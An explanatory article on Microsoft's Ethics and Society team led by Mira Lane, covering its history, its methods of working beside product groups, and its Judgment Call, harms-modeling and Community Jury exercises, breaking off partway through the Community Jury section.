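# Mira Lane and the Mission and Methods of Microsoft's Ethics and Society Team

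## Why the team was created and where it sat inside Microsoft

Ethics and Society was a team at Microsoft that worked with engineers there on the social effects of products built with artificial intelligence (AI). Mira Lane, a designer and technologist, led it. The team was part of Cloud + AI, the engineering organization behind Microsoft's cloud and AI services. Its staff included user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists. The team took this form around April 2018, had about 30 people in late 2020, and closed in March 2023.

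Microsoft also had a committee that advised its executives on AI and, from 2019, an office that wrote company-wide rules. The Ethics and Society team worked alongside the people building particular products. According to Lane, the team grew out of a condition she set before accepting her first job in the company's AI division.

### Lane's career and the two founding stories

Lane studied at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where the mathematics department teaches computer science, and gained a grounding in both subjects. She went on to work as a developer, a program manager and a designer, and she holds patents on software platforms and collaboration tools. She is also an artist who began with printmaking and painting and later made videos that film festivals have shown. She combined her technical and artistic work when she persuaded some Microsoft researchers to help her train an image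 generator on her own art. She told Halmi in *Role Models in AI*, an interview series from the education group AI4ALL, that she would never present the output as finished work but that it made a good starting point. She also said that with any technology, she was interested in finding "where the edges are."

Lane has given two accounts of how the team began. In one, from the TWIML AI podcast interview *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane* (February 2019), she spent three months during a sabbatical making art and thinking about her career, and grew uneasy about where technology was going and how people talked about it. Back at Microsoft, she looked for a role in AI and found that the AI and Research group wanted a design manager. She agreed to take the job only if the work included ethics.

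Lane doesn't mention a sabbatical in the interview with Halmi. She says there that she wrote an internal paper about artists and technology and sent it to a few vice presidents. One of them was starting a new business group inside AI and Research and proposed that she run his design team. She accepted on the condition that she also run an ethics group.

Lane looked for the job in one version and was approached about it in the other. The two are not hard to reconcile, since sending a paper to several vice presidents can be a way of looking for work. The version she gave Halmi is probably the better guide to the details, because it seems to date from the winter of 2017–18, about a year before the podcast, and it mentions a specific document and a specific offer. Both versions place the job in the same division and attach the same condition to it, but Lane is the only source for both.

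Lane did not name the vice president, but the most likely candidate is Gurdeep Singh Pall. According to Singh in *The Futurist Technologist*, a short profile, Pall became corporate vice president for Business AI in early 2017, and his job involved working with designers and ethicists. That matches Lane's description, but identifying him as the vice president is still an inference.

The timing helps explain why she thought the condition was worth setting. Microsoft (2016) had announced the AI and Research group that September. Harry Shum, who led it, wrote on Microsoft's blog in July 2017 that it brought together about 7,500 people from the research labs and from product groups such as Bing and Cortana. Its purpose was to get research into products faster. Lane's own group had to work out how to turn AI research into things the company could sell, and she told TWIML AI that new techniques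 were by then reaching the market fairly quickly. Because there was less time between a research result and a product, she thought it was time to make considering harms a formal practice.

### Dates, names and reporting lines

The best evidence for a founding date comes from Arathi Sethumadhavan, who headed user research at Ethics and Society. In PolicyViz's *Episode #185*, a podcast interview from late 2020, she said the team had started "in its current state" in about April 2018. Her manager had previously led a similar team called Biz AI and Ethics. That fits the title Lane held when she spoke to Halmi, which was Director of Design & Ethics in Artificial Intelligence for Business.

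A company reorganization probably explains the change. On 29 March 2018 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced two new engineering organizations in an email to all staff (Nadella, 2018, *Satya Nadella email to employees*). One was the Cloud + AI Platform under Scott Guthrie. The new structure split up Pall's Business AI teams. Those working on customer service, marketing and sales went to the business applications group. Pall's Ambient Intelligence team went to a new group under Alex Kipman, which combined speech, vision and mixed reality (digital images overlaid on physical surroundings). Nadella did not mention Lane's team, but the business group that had housed it was being broken up within days of the date Sethumadhavan gave.

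By February 2019 Lane's title was Partner Director for Ethics and Society. She told TWIML AI that she worked in an engineering group covering speech, language and vision. Sethumadhavan later listed her own areas as speech, computer vision and mixed reality. These areas look much like those of Kipman's organization, and also like those of a group called Cognition, which worked on augmented and virtual reality, computer vision and AI. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), an article about Microsoft's practices written with Brian Green and Daniel Lim, describes how Cognition's employees agreed personal responsible-AI goals with their managers twice a year. It does not connect Cognition with Lane's team. Ethics and Society was clearly part of Cloud + AI, but its place inside Cognition is plausible but unconfirmed.

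Lane took the design post some time after September 2016, and probably in 2017 if Pall was the vice president who hired her. Neither she nor Sethumadhavan said when the earlier ethics group started or when the new name came into use. April 2018 is therefore when the team began under its later arrangement, but its work started somewhat earlier.

### Ethics as a design problem

Lane set out the team's purpose most directly in *Responsible innovation*, an essay on Microsoft's design site. She wrote that design schools do not traditionally teach ethics and that people often fail to see ethics as a design problem. She defined design broadly, as "the act of considered construction," which includes an engineer choosing a default setting as well as a person drawing the screen. On that view, an ethical failure in a product can begin when someone makes an ordinary decision without considering who will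 bear the consequences.

Lane made a similar complaint about engineers, telling TWIML AI that no graduating computer scientist had taken an ethics class, although their work affected democracy and civil liberties. That is an overstatement, since some computer science degrees include ethics. She was more persuasive in observing that engineers routinely asked how an attacker might break into a system, but had no similar routine for asking how the system, working as intended, might hurt a person or a community. Designers did ask about people, but mostly about an ideal customer.

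Lane called the missing routine responsible innovation. It meant anticipating where a technology might go, including its uses inside larger systems and at large scale. It also meant looking honestly at the team's biases and motives, inviting in people who would object to the product, and checking the result against the company's stated principles. She wanted every engineer to ask such questions, because otherwise only "small pockets" of specialists would.

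Lane and Sethumadhavan also made a commercial case for ethics. On another podcast, EqualAI's *Mira Lane (Microsoft): Can compassion lead to better AI?*, Lane talked about getting people to see responsible AI as adding value rather than as a tax. Sethumadhavan likewise told PolicyViz that ethics could be a competitive advantage. Lane's usual example was speech recognition, where customers want a system that recognizes women's voices as well as men's, so the fairer system is also the better product. The example is sound but convenient, because the people harmed are also the product's users. Sethumadhavan's definition of ethics extended to people who are not paying customers, and the commercial argument is weaker for them. For example, a voice actor who loses work to a synthetic voice may have no influence on its sales.

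### Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and the champions

Microsoft had its own reasons to want this kind of work. In 2016 it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and publicly apologized after users manipulated it into posting offensive messages. Green and Lim traced the company's AI principles to that episode. Nadella set out a first group of principles and goals in 2016, and in 2018 the company settled on six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These principles are broad, so an engineer who accepts all six still has to decide whose voices to collect for a speech system and what to tell the speakers. Several groups formed to help engineers apply the principles, and they took different approaches.

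The oldest was the Aether Committee, an advisory body with members from across the company. Its name stood for "AI and ethics in engineering and research," to which Microsoft later added "effects." According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, Horvitz, who directed Microsoft Research, founded it in 2016 with Brad Smith, the company's president, but the same page gives 2017 as its first year. In July 2017, Horvitz wrote in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* (2017) that Microsoft had "recently announced" the committee, and Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans* reported it that year as a new panel. The founders may have agreed on the committee in 2016 and begun its regular work in 2017. Accounts also differ on who founded it. In his 2018 email, Nadella credited Smith and Shum and did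 not mention Horvitz.

Aether gave advice, but some of it had consequences. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI, meaning projects that needed special review before release. A project qualified if its use or misuse had a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- causing a person serious physical or psychological injury;
- damaging a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work, housing or health care;
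- restricting a person's human rights.

A committee then studied the case, compared it with earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team. Some reviews led Microsoft to limit what it would do for a customer or turn the customer down.

In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the sensitive-uses review. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, came to lead the Office. Its staff worked with Aether's experts on the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the six principles into requirements for teams that build or deploy AI. Microsoft's training material on AI governance lists four functions for the Office: setting internal rules, preparing staff and customers to follow them, reviewing sensitive cases, and helping shape public policy. No longer handling routine cases, Aether concentrated on new problems. Its later studies included early versions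 of the GPT-4 language model and of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, months before their general release.

A third group, Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, or RAISE, helped engineers put responsible-AI tools and systems into use. Microsoft also had "champions," employees whose managers nominated them to advise colleagues on top of their full-time jobs. They explained the rules, passed difficult cases upward and, in Microsoft's phrase, concentrated on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing." The company called the whole arrangement hub-and-spoke, with central bodies as the hub and the champions as the spokes. It had used the same model for privacy, security and accessibility.

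Green and Lim listed Aether, the Office and RAISE as the hub and did not name Lane's Ethics and Society team. The team still existed that March, when Byford and Young (2021) recorded a conversation with one of its members for *54. The business of AI ethics with Josie Young*. Green and Lim did praise Judgment Call and Community Jury, two exercises that Lane's team had published, and Custom Neural Voice, a synthetic-voice service; Sethumadhavan described the team's work on that kind of service to PolicyViz. Green and Lim's article is a short summary of a white paper, the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), which is worth checking before taking the omission as a sign of low standing. The team may also have been left out because the hub consisted of bodies serving the whole company, while Ethics and Society belonged to one engineering organization. Microsoft's training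 material mentions that some engineering groups had assembled their own teams to help them follow the company's rules, but names none of them.

### Lane's case for working at two levels

Lane thought a company needed both a corporate ethics body, such as Aether, and an ethics team in engineering, such as hers. When TWIML AI's host asked her where ethics work should live in an organization, she said "everywhere," which she called a terrible answer. She then explained how the two groups would work together. The corporate body establishes values and guidelines, and the engineering team tries to apply them to real products and reports back on where they worked and where they did not. The team also runs into problems the corporate body had not considered, and can ask whether these call for a broader principle.

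She thinks each level fails without the other. A corporate body without a link to engineering risks producing "PR speak," principles that sound good and change nothing. Without a corporate body, engineering teams will each solve problems locally, and their solutions may not reflect any principles the company could recognize as its own. Regular feedback between the two levels is supposed to correct both problems by testing the principles in practice and using them to keep the teams' work consistent.

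The reasoning is sensible, and the first danger is familiar in corporate ethics, but Lane offered little evidence for the remedy. She called the partnership with Aether powerful and productive, but gave no example of her team's experience leading the committee to revise a principle. She was also describing her own team in a podcast series that Microsoft sponsored, though she did call the arrangement an experiment.

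Her account also leaves open what happened when a product team considered advice from both Aether and Lane's team and decided not to follow it. The two groups gave each other feedback, but both were advisory, and product teams could dispute the recommendations from Lane's team. The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft created in the same year as the interview, supplied some of the missing authority by setting requirements and running the sensitive-uses review.

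The argument also does not show that the engineering level needs a dedicated team. Crampton wrote on Microsoft's blog in 2023 that no single team or discipline could have met the company's objectives, and that Microsoft had therefore spread responsibility through its business groups, with senior leaders in charge and champions in support. Lane could have agreed with nearly all of that. The difference is in how much time the people working near the products have. A champion with another full-time job can explain a rule or pass on a worrying case, but interviewing the people a product might affect, and designing alternatives while the engineers are still building it, requires specialists who have time for that work.

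## How the team worked beside product groups

Ethics and Society began its work on a product by getting the agreement of the people in charge of it. Sethumadhavan told PolicyViz that her team had a "formal handshake" with each product's leaders, and that their support helped a great deal when she needed to persuade their staff. The two teams then worked on the product at the same time. Put in order, the method that Lane described to TWIML AI had four steps:

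1. The team's researchers interviewed the kinds of people the product would affect.
2. They took what they had learned to the product team.
3. While the engineers built their version, Ethics and Society designed several alternatives, which both teams could try out and combine.
4. If the product team disagreed with a recommendation, Lane's team asked it to say why and to give its evidence.

The third step most distinguishes the team's approach from an ordinary review, in which a reviewer can tell engineers that a feature is intrusive and leave them to find something better. Lane expected engineers to say they had no time to think about it, so her team brought them options "A, B, C, D, and E." The team had the skills partly because, as Lane told Halmi, her earlier group had done all the design work for Microsoft's AI for Business organization.

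Lane admitted that some product teams might not enjoy the fourth step. Asking for evidence makes it harder to dismiss a recommendation as a matter of taste, but it may favor the product team. Before a release, the evidence of harm is mostly interviews and comparisons with other products, while a product team can often count customer requests and engineering hours. The ethics team could therefore lose an argument about a serious harm if the harm is rare or develops slowly.

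### Who did the work

Sethumadhavan, who led the user researchers, had a doctorate in engineering psychology and had worked on aviation systems and medical devices. Josh Lovejoy led design, according to a speaker biography from AWE. Managers such as Sharon Lo and Josie Young worked directly with product teams.

Sethumadhavan expected Microsoft's engineers and data scientists to think through who might gain or lose from their work, but not to interview the public, which she considered a different skill. Her researchers ran interviews and large opinion surveys and arranged for product teams to hear directly from people a product might affect. They deliberately recruited people whom product research often leaves out, including people with speech or visual impairments, members of racial minorities and introverts. They also looked for people who might never use a product but could lose work because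 of it. When the team lacked expertise, it consulted specialists in fields such as human rights and technology law.

Some of the team's work concerned data. Hired's *Design Researcher 2*, a reposted Microsoft job advertisement for the team, describes a role that included advising on how to recruit a varied group of people to supply data, make the consent process clear to them, and label the data. A speech system trained on too narrow a set of voices will work badly for other speakers, and better interface design can't do much to fix that.

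### The meeting-room device

Lane said most of the team's projects were confidential, but she could discuss a device that identified the people in a meeting and transcribed what they said. Microsoft had shown it at Build, its conference for software developers. It was probably the black cone covered in Engadget's *Microsoft's AI cone recognizes faces and voices during meetings* (2018). The cone recognized participants as they walked in and translated the conversation for people joining remotely. As a manager, Lane liked the idea of a record of who attended and what they agreed to do.

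Her team asked how the device would affect different people in the room. The interviews suggested that people act differently when something is monitoring them, and that the effect is greater for women, minorities and junior staff. Some might talk less, and a manager's presence could also change how they behaved. Lane said these findings matched well-established research. She gave no sample size or outcome measure, such as how long each person spoke with and without the device, and she was not sure whether the change made meetings better or worse. The interviews were a good reason to design the device carefully, but they don't show how large the effect was or whether a different design reduced it.

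Sam Charrington, the podcast's host, said he first thought of hiding the device so that nobody would change their behavior. Lane answered, "Don't hide it," and said hiding it would cause many problems, though she didn't list them. The most obvious is that people can't object to a recorder they don't know about. They might speak more freely, but only because they had lost the chance to decide what was recorded.

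Lane's team advised the product team to put privacy first and let people opt in. It did not propose one rule for every meeting. Who had which idea hardly matters in a brainstorming session, but people preparing a product launch may need to know exactly who promised to do what.

Lane did not say what the product team did with this advice. Microsoft now offers a similar product, Intelligent Speakers, for its Teams meeting software. Employees must enroll their voices before it can name them, they can later withdraw, and they can add only their own names to a transcript. Someone in the room can turn off voice identification for the whole meeting. These settings fit the team's advice, but Microsoft does not credit the team in its instructions, and privacy law could have led to the same choices.

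Opting in also solves only part of the problem, because a person who hasn't enrolled still appears in the transcript under a label such as "Speaker 1." Microsoft recommends the product for rooms of eight to ten people, where colleagues could often work out who the speaker was. A junior employee who is nervous about being recorded would still have a reason to keep quiet.

### Connected Spaces

Microsoft Design's *Slowing down to speed up* describes the team's work on Connected Spaces, a product that used video cameras to show retailers how people moved through a store and where staff were needed. The product tracked movement and location but did not identify individuals or analyze their faces. The team's researchers asked people what worried them about the system and which protections reassured them, then used the answers to write guidance for store owners on explaining the cameras to shoppers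 and employees.

The team's designers also worked with data scientists to map how the product's models interacted and where they could go wrong. For example, a mannequin might block a camera. Users also caused errors when the software asked them to mark the area they wanted to study. Many drew a box around a promotional display, but the box needed to be on the floor because the system measured where people stood. These findings led to changes in the setup instructions, the dashboard and the models.

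This is Microsoft's own account of a product it was about to preview, and it gives no error rates from before or after the changes. It is still better evidence than the meeting-room story because it identifies a specific mistake and the parts of the product that changed. It also shows how much of the team's work overlapped with ordinary product design, since a box in the wrong place mainly hurts the retailer, who gets bad numbers.

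### Lane's framework for responsible innovation

Lane told TWIML AI that her framework for responsible innovation had "five big components." She did not number them as she described them, and only four are easy to pick out: anticipation, reflection on the team's own motives, diverse voices, and principles and values. She wanted teams to include diverse voices by welcoming people who objected to a product, rather than merely tolerating them.

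The fifth may be the ability to adapt. Sethumadhavan gave PolicyViz a similar list that ended with responding to new knowledge as regulations and public events change how people feel about a technology. Lane may instead have meant the culture of the organization, which she discussed next.

To anticipate a product's effects, designers had to work differently. Lane usually drew on the design writer Don Norman, who distinguishes how a product looks and feels, how it functions, and how it makes its owner feel about themselves. These all concern one person and one object. Lane wanted her designers to also ask what a product would do to a community, and she borrowed ideas from sustainable agriculture, where changing one part of an ecosystem can affect many others. She said no ready-made framework existed for this and her team was building one as it went.

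The team gave extra scrutiny to what Lane called "consequential" scenarios, which included automated decisions and other high-stakes uses. In many of these cases, and where a system might deceive someone, she thought designers should assume by default that they needed to tell people about the AI. Charrington had raised the example of Google Duplex, which phoned people in a realistic voice. Lane would not make disclosure a universal rule, because people's expectations depend on the setting and change over time. She pointed out that many travelers had come to accept face recognition at airports, while people had rejected Google Glass, glasses with a camera, because they did not want strangers recording them in bars.

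Sethumadhavan's team advised against using a highly realistic synthetic voice to answer emergency calls, even if the voice disclosed that it was artificial, because callers tend to assume that a system that sounds human is also highly capable. Lane's category of consequential scenarios is less precise than the criteria Microsoft used for sensitive uses. She didn't say who decided which scenarios qualified or exactly what the additional scrutiny involved.

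### Teaching the practice to other employees

A team of about 30 could work directly on only a few products, so it also tried to change how other employees worked. Lane had found a wide gap between what engineers were discussing and what designers understood. Her team created an intensive two-day workshop on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and ran it every quarter. The instructors explained neural networks using terms that designers knew from Photoshop. Participants then got up and acted out a simple network, and later wrote some Python code.

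The aim was to help designers talk usefully with engineers about systems that work with probabilities and can change as they learn. A designer used to software that always gives the same response might not think to plan for a system's wrong guess. Engineers and program managers started coming as well. Lane took the demand as a good sign but did not report whether attendees designed anything differently afterward.

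When employees demonstrated a technology at all-hands meetings, Lane's group had them show its "dark side" too. Lane said nobody wants to present the bad side of their own work, and she hoped that making it routine would make it acceptable. The team's card game, Judgment Call, had a similar purpose.

The team also adapted an idea from *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), a paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. A datasheet records how someone collected a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. Lane compared it to a nutrition label. The published versions were long, so her group planned to build a small core into Microsoft's engineering systems and add features such as version tracking later. The group was also reviewing how it collected data. Lane considered the internal benefit as important as publishing. A Microsoft group that wanted to reuse another's data needed to know what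 the data contained and whether it had the right to use it.

Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, which they did not name, and found that people tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section. They removed the section and spread the questions through the stages of creating a dataset. Their finding supports Lane's general approach, since she wanted ethical questions to come up during ordinary engineering work. However, her account of the shortened datasheet describes work in progress, and she did not say how many teams had adopted it.

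The responsible-AI goals in Cognition's staff reviews were a stronger incentive, and the World Economic Forum reported that Microsoft was extending them to other groups. It isn't clear that Lane's team had anything to do with the goals. Sethumadhavan said her team had to do a lot of work on giving people incentives to prioritize ethics, so it may have encouraged the idea, but she did not mention Cognition's reviews.

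### Added value or a tax

On EqualAI's podcast, Lane described responsible AI as added value, not a tax. She said she rarely heard complaints at Microsoft that ethics would hurt profits, and that engineers were more likely to ask how to put it into practice. She thought talking about making a better product was more productive than only philosophizing.

This way of persuading people seems to have worked for others too. Young said on Byford and Young's podcast that she sometimes avoided the word "ethics" because it had provoked immediate resistance. In an earlier job, she had struggled to convince a client to talk to the people its system would affect, until she pointed out that the client's data scientist needed to understand the context of the training data. She found Microsoft easier because its leaders already supported the company's AI principles.

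The claim is harder to verify, but Microsoft's synthetic-voice service, Custom Neural Voice, is a good test of it. The service needed only 500 to 1,000 recorded utterances to imitate a person, so a fraudster could do a lot of damage with it. After research by Ethics and Society, including conversations with voice actors, Microsoft limited the service to companies it had vetted. According to a Brown Alumni Magazine profile of Lo, customers had to confirm that they had voice actors' written and informed consent. One company wanted to recreate the voices of people who had died. Lo's team decided against it because the dead could not have known this would be possible and so had never clearly consented.

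Microsoft gave up business by doing this, since it turned away a willing customer and the vetting must have put off some others. Sethumadhavan would answer that preventing harm builds trust in the brand, and a widely reported fraud could well have cost Microsoft more than the lost sales. But neither she nor Lo gave figures for lost sales, the cost of vetting or the harm avoided. Ben Byford, Young's host, explained that such figures are scarce because when ethics work succeeds, nobody sees what would have happened without it.

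The decision about the dead also did not depend on sales. Lo's team objected to the lack of consent, which would have been just as valid an objection if the customer had been very profitable. Lane's argument is useful in the many cases where a fairer product is also a better one, as with speech recognition. But a company that accepted only that argument would have no reason to turn down a harmful product that made money. The same applies to arguments about saving time. Interviews and alternative designs take staff time even when they don't delay a launch, and *Slowing down to speed up* does not say how much time the team's work took or saved.

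### Arriving late, with advice

The team sometimes joined a product after work on it had begun. Lo described "coming to a team where they've worked on [a product] for months" and then asking everyone to brainstorm the ways it could hurt people. Microsoft said, however, that Ethics and Society had worked on Connected Spaces from the start. Sethumadhavan recommended talking to affected people at every stage, from the first idea until after release.

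Arriving late limits what the ethics team can change. Sethumadhavan's first piece of advice to developers was to ask whether a problem needed technology at all. That question is reasonable in the first week. After several months, the product team has a budget, a working prototype and probably a launch date. Ethics specialists can still improve the consent screen or restrict who may buy the product, but they will find it much harder to argue against building it.

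The team also had to rely on persuasion. Lane spoke of giving recommendations, and the job advertisement mostly used the same word or "guidance." A former member said the team "created rules where there were none," according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*. Some of its advice became binding. Sethumadhavan said the guidelines on being open with voice actors went into the synthetic-voice service's terms and conditions. Lo's team could apparently also refuse a particular customer, but only after Microsoft had agreed to restrict access to that service. Neither Lane nor her colleagues described a power to stop a product's release.

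## How to run the team's three published exercises

Ethics and Society also published three exercises that product teams could run. Judgment Call is a card game in which players imagine what could go wrong with a product. Harms modeling helps a team decide which problems matter most. In a Community Jury, the team finds out whether the people affected agree. A team can use any of these alone, but they also make sense in that order. Lane used a car's voice recognition system as an example when she explained the game to TWIML AI, and the same product can go through all three exercises.

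In October 2024, more than a year and a half after the team closed, Microsoft still listed all three exercises in its guide for developers. By July 2025 it had removed Judgment Call and Community Jury, and in May 2026 it still offered only harms modeling, which it now called an "informal framework." Microsoft gives no reason in the guide. Harms modeling is the easiest to keep because one employee can do it alone, while Judgment Call needs a group and Community Jury needs outsiders, but that may have nothing to do with Microsoft's decision.

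### Judgment Call

Players write reviews of a product still in development, each in the voice of someone it affects. IoF2020's *Review Break*, an adaptation for companies developing farm technology, recommends three to eight players and 60 to 90 minutes. The group should include people from different areas, such as engineering, sales and finance, and everyone needs to know what the product is supposed to do. One person leads the game. A team without the published deck can make its own from index cards, with stakeholders on one set, Microsoft's six AI principles on another, and ratings from one to five stars on a third.

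The game has four stages of 10 to 15 minutes each, according to Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, who kept the original timings when they made a digital version:

1. List the stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use the product, so for the car they include the driver and any passenger who gives it commands. Indirect stakeholders don't use it but feel its effects, like a passenger whose conversation the microphone picks up. Excluded stakeholders can't use it, like a driver who is unable to speak.
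2. Deal each player a stakeholder, a principle and a star rating, and write the reviews. It helps to imagine a feature of the product, then that person's experience of it, and only then start writing. Four lines is a reasonable minimum.
3. Collect the reviews, shuffle them, hand them out again and read them aloud. Pick out the problems that keep coming up and those that would do the most damage.
4. Propose fixes and choose the best one. Give the review cards to whoever is responsible for developing the product.

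Players can write two or three reviews each, drawing a new hand every time. *Review Break* suggests that beginners write one and discuss it before going on.

In Lane's example, the stakeholder is a woman in the car and the rating is one star. Lane thought the woman would probably write "I had to yell a lot" and complain that the system didn't recognize her. Lane didn't say which principle the player held, but fairness would fit, because the player would then have to ask why this driver has to yell when others don't.

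Another player might draw a car thief and five stars, and write a delighted review of a car that unlocks for anyone who can imitate its owner. The stars show how the stakeholder feels about the product, which can be very different from how good the product is. IoF2020 includes a satisfied hacker for the same reason.

If several reviews come from people whose speech the system can't recognize, the group has found a recurring problem. The group could propose measuring the error rate separately for women and men, collecting more speech from the drivers the system fails to recognize, and keeping a physical button for anything a driver needs in a hurry. Lane wanted her team to track and fix the problems found in the game, so each one should be assigned to someone before the session ends.

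*Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) presented the game at a design conference as a way to bring out ethical concerns about technology. The game's stakeholder and principle cards come from an existing method called value sensitive design. Designers using this method treat values such as privacy, trust and autonomy as things they can build into a product, and begin by asking whom the product affects and what those people care about. The game's made-up review is a small piece of design fiction, another existing method, which uses invented objects or stories to get people discussing a technology before it exists.

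The aim was to surface concerns, so a session can succeed by that measure even if the product never changes. Quality is also hard to judge because, as Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum point out in *Evaluating Design Fiction*, nobody has settled what makes a design fiction good or bad. A funny review may start as lively a discussion as an accurate one.

The game is most useful early in a project, when a team hasn't yet talked about harm and nobody wants to be the first to criticize. Lane thought people naturally avoid conflict and that a game makes it safer to disagree. A junior engineer who wouldn't tell a manager that the microphone is a bad idea can make that criticism while playing the role of an angry passenger.

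The main danger is that the team relies on imagined stakeholders instead of real ones. A group of men could write a convincing one-star review and still misunderstand what bothers the driver. She may be bothered less by having to yell than by the system responding to her husband the first time. Lane wrote for Microsoft that the game does not replace user research. It's safer to use each review to find questions for interviews with real stakeholders.

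### Evidence from a digital version

Seo and colleagues, most of them at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested their version in a September 2026 study with 45 science and engineering undergraduates. Each of the 15 groups had three students, three AI participants, and an AI facilitator that managed turns and summarized the discussion. One AI participant emphasized caring for marginalized people, another duties and principles, and the third practical solutions. The groups spent about an hour discussing a contact lens with a tiny camera that helps its wearer remember things, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*.

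Before and after the session, the students rated their own ethical sensitivity, which Seo and colleagues divided into awareness of ethical issues and reasoning about consequences. Awareness rose by 1.43 standard deviations and reasoning by 1.28 (Cohen's d). Researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large, and the probability of seeing such changes by chance was below one in a thousand. In interviews, students said that naming stakeholders and writing reviews had raised their awareness most. One said that, as an engineering student, they usually went "straight into the problem and solution."

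The study can't show that the game caused these changes, because it had no control group. A good lecture, or any unfamiliar activity about ethics, might have produced similar scores. The students also filled in the second survey immediately after the game, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. And they were rating themselves on statements such as being aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups. They had just spent an hour discussing that, so they were likely to agree more strongly.

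The AI participants make it still harder to draw conclusions about the card game. Students directed 59 of their 74 questions, or about 80%, to the AI participants, when an even spread would have given them 60%. Some explained that questioning an AI was less awkward than questioning a person. Students still rated their human groupmates higher for contribution, diversity of perspective and influence, and many found the AI participants too agreeable. Colleagues playing with cards have only each other to question, which could make their discussion more valuable or more guarded.

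The students also had no real product to change. The results are a reason to try the game in a classroom, but they are not evidence that product teams who play it build better products.

### Harms modeling

Harms modeling uses a table instead of invented reviews. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* tells teams to start by defining the product's purpose, uses and stakeholders. The purpose of the car system might be to let drivers make calls, get directions and adjust the controls while keeping their hands on the wheel. The uses should cover difficult conditions, such as highway noise or children shouting in the back seat.

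The team can reuse its stakeholder list from Judgment Call, but Microsoft's categories are broader and include the project's sponsors, the people building it, and marginalized groups such as children and older adults. For each group, including customers, the team asks what its members value, how they should benefit, and how the technology could hurt them.

It then works through four categories of harm, which Microsoft divides into ten types in its rating table:

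- risk of injury, covering physical or infrastructure damage and emotional or psychological distress;
- denial of consequential services, covering lost opportunities and economic loss;
- infringement on human rights, covering loss of dignity, liberty or privacy, and environmental impact;
- erosion of social and democratic structures, covering manipulation and social detriment.

These types are still quite abstract, but John Maeda's condensed list, which he posted on the code-sharing site GitHub as johnmaeda (2023), gives a question and an example for each of the more specific harms within them. Under physical injury, the question is how a failure of the technology would affect people, and the example is an automatic door that doesn't detect a wheelchair.

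Microsoft recommends describing each harm in a sentence that names the feature, the situation and the person affected. It has separate sentence patterns for intended uses, unintended uses, system errors and deliberate misuse. For a system error in the car, the team might write, "If voice control fails to recognize a driver who asks it to clear the windshield, she could take her eyes off the road to find the button." For misuse, it might write that a thief could play a recording of the owner's voice to unlock the doors.

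The last step is to rate each harm by its severity (how badly it affects someone), scale (how widely people feel it), probability (how likely it is) and frequency (how often it happens). The team then gives the harm an overall potential of low, moderate or high. Microsoft's rating table uses these four factors, as does the figure in Lane's essay for Microsoft, but the essay's text lists severity, impact, frequency and likelihood instead.

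Three rows for the car might look like this. The ratings are only an illustration and do not describe a real system.

| Type of harm | What could happen | Severity | Scale | Probability | Frequency | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | A driver looks away from the road after the system fails to understand her | High | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Opportunity loss | Women and speakers of some dialects can't use functions that work for other drivers | Moderate | High | High | High | High |
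| Privacy loss | The system records a passenger who doesn't know it is listening | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

A team should write down its reasons for each rating. For the second row, it could cite 2020 research, reported in MSDynamicsWorld's *Azure Updates*, that found Microsoft's speech-to-text software made twice as many errors for many African American users as for white users. That is a good reason not to call the problem unlikely until someone has tested for it, although the finding isn't about this system or women's voices.

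Harms modeling is the right choice when a team needs to decide which problems to fix first. Microsoft says one person can do it but prefers a group that includes developers, designers, researchers and the people making business decisions.

Its weakness is that the ratings look more exact than they are. Microsoft's table has no formula for combining the four factors, and a note in it describes the assessment as qualitative. The distracted driver gets a moderate rating above because a crash is unlikely, but another team could reasonably choose high because a crash can kill someone. Microsoft's training module *Identify potential harms* states that ranking harms "can be subjective." Its example is a cooking assistant that might provide a recipe for poison, which is worse than a wrong cooking time but probably much rarer.

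A completed table also doesn't show how much thought went into it. Maeda posted a draft prompt on GitHub for generating the whole table with an AI model from a description of the product, its users and the company's reputation. The result could look much like a table that a team had spent an afternoon debating.

Averages can mislead as well. If the car misunderstands 5% of commands, every driver might be mildly annoyed, or one in twenty might be unable to use the system at all. C2PA, a coalition that develops a technical standard for showing where media came from, addressed this when it adapted Microsoft's exercise by also asking whether a harm would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups. It consulted its own experts about the ratings, then outsiders likely to be affected, and planned to keep revising the assessment after products came into use.

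Most product teams can't run a consultation like that, but they can at least have several people rate the harms. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool for anticipating harms from AI applications, seven researchers scored the likelihood and severity of harms that 42 Google employees had listed. The study compared its new tool with Microsoft's exercise combined with an academic list of harms. A car team could ask three colleagues to fill in the table separately, then spend the meeting on the rows where they disagree.

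### Community Jury

A Community Jury lets people affected by a product question its makers and work with them on changes. Lane recommended choosing jurors who reflect the diversity of the community the product will serve. Her criteria included age, gender identity, race, ethnicity, introversion, attitudes to privacy, and difficulties with speech, vision or mobility. For the car, the team might invite women with quiet voices, people with different accents, someone who stammers, a parent who drives with noisy children, and someone who doesn't want a microphone in the car.

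The engineers, designers and project managers should attend, along with anyone else needed to answer detailed questions. A neutral moderator runs the session, which Microsoft says should last at least 1.5 to 3 hours so that jurors have time to absorb new information. The car team could divide two and a half hours as follows:

1. For 20 minutes, the engineers explain what the system listens for, what it stores and whose voices they have tested.
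2. For 30 minutes, the jurors question them.
3. For 50 minutes, the jurors discuss what they have heard, with the moderator making sure the quieter ones get to speak.
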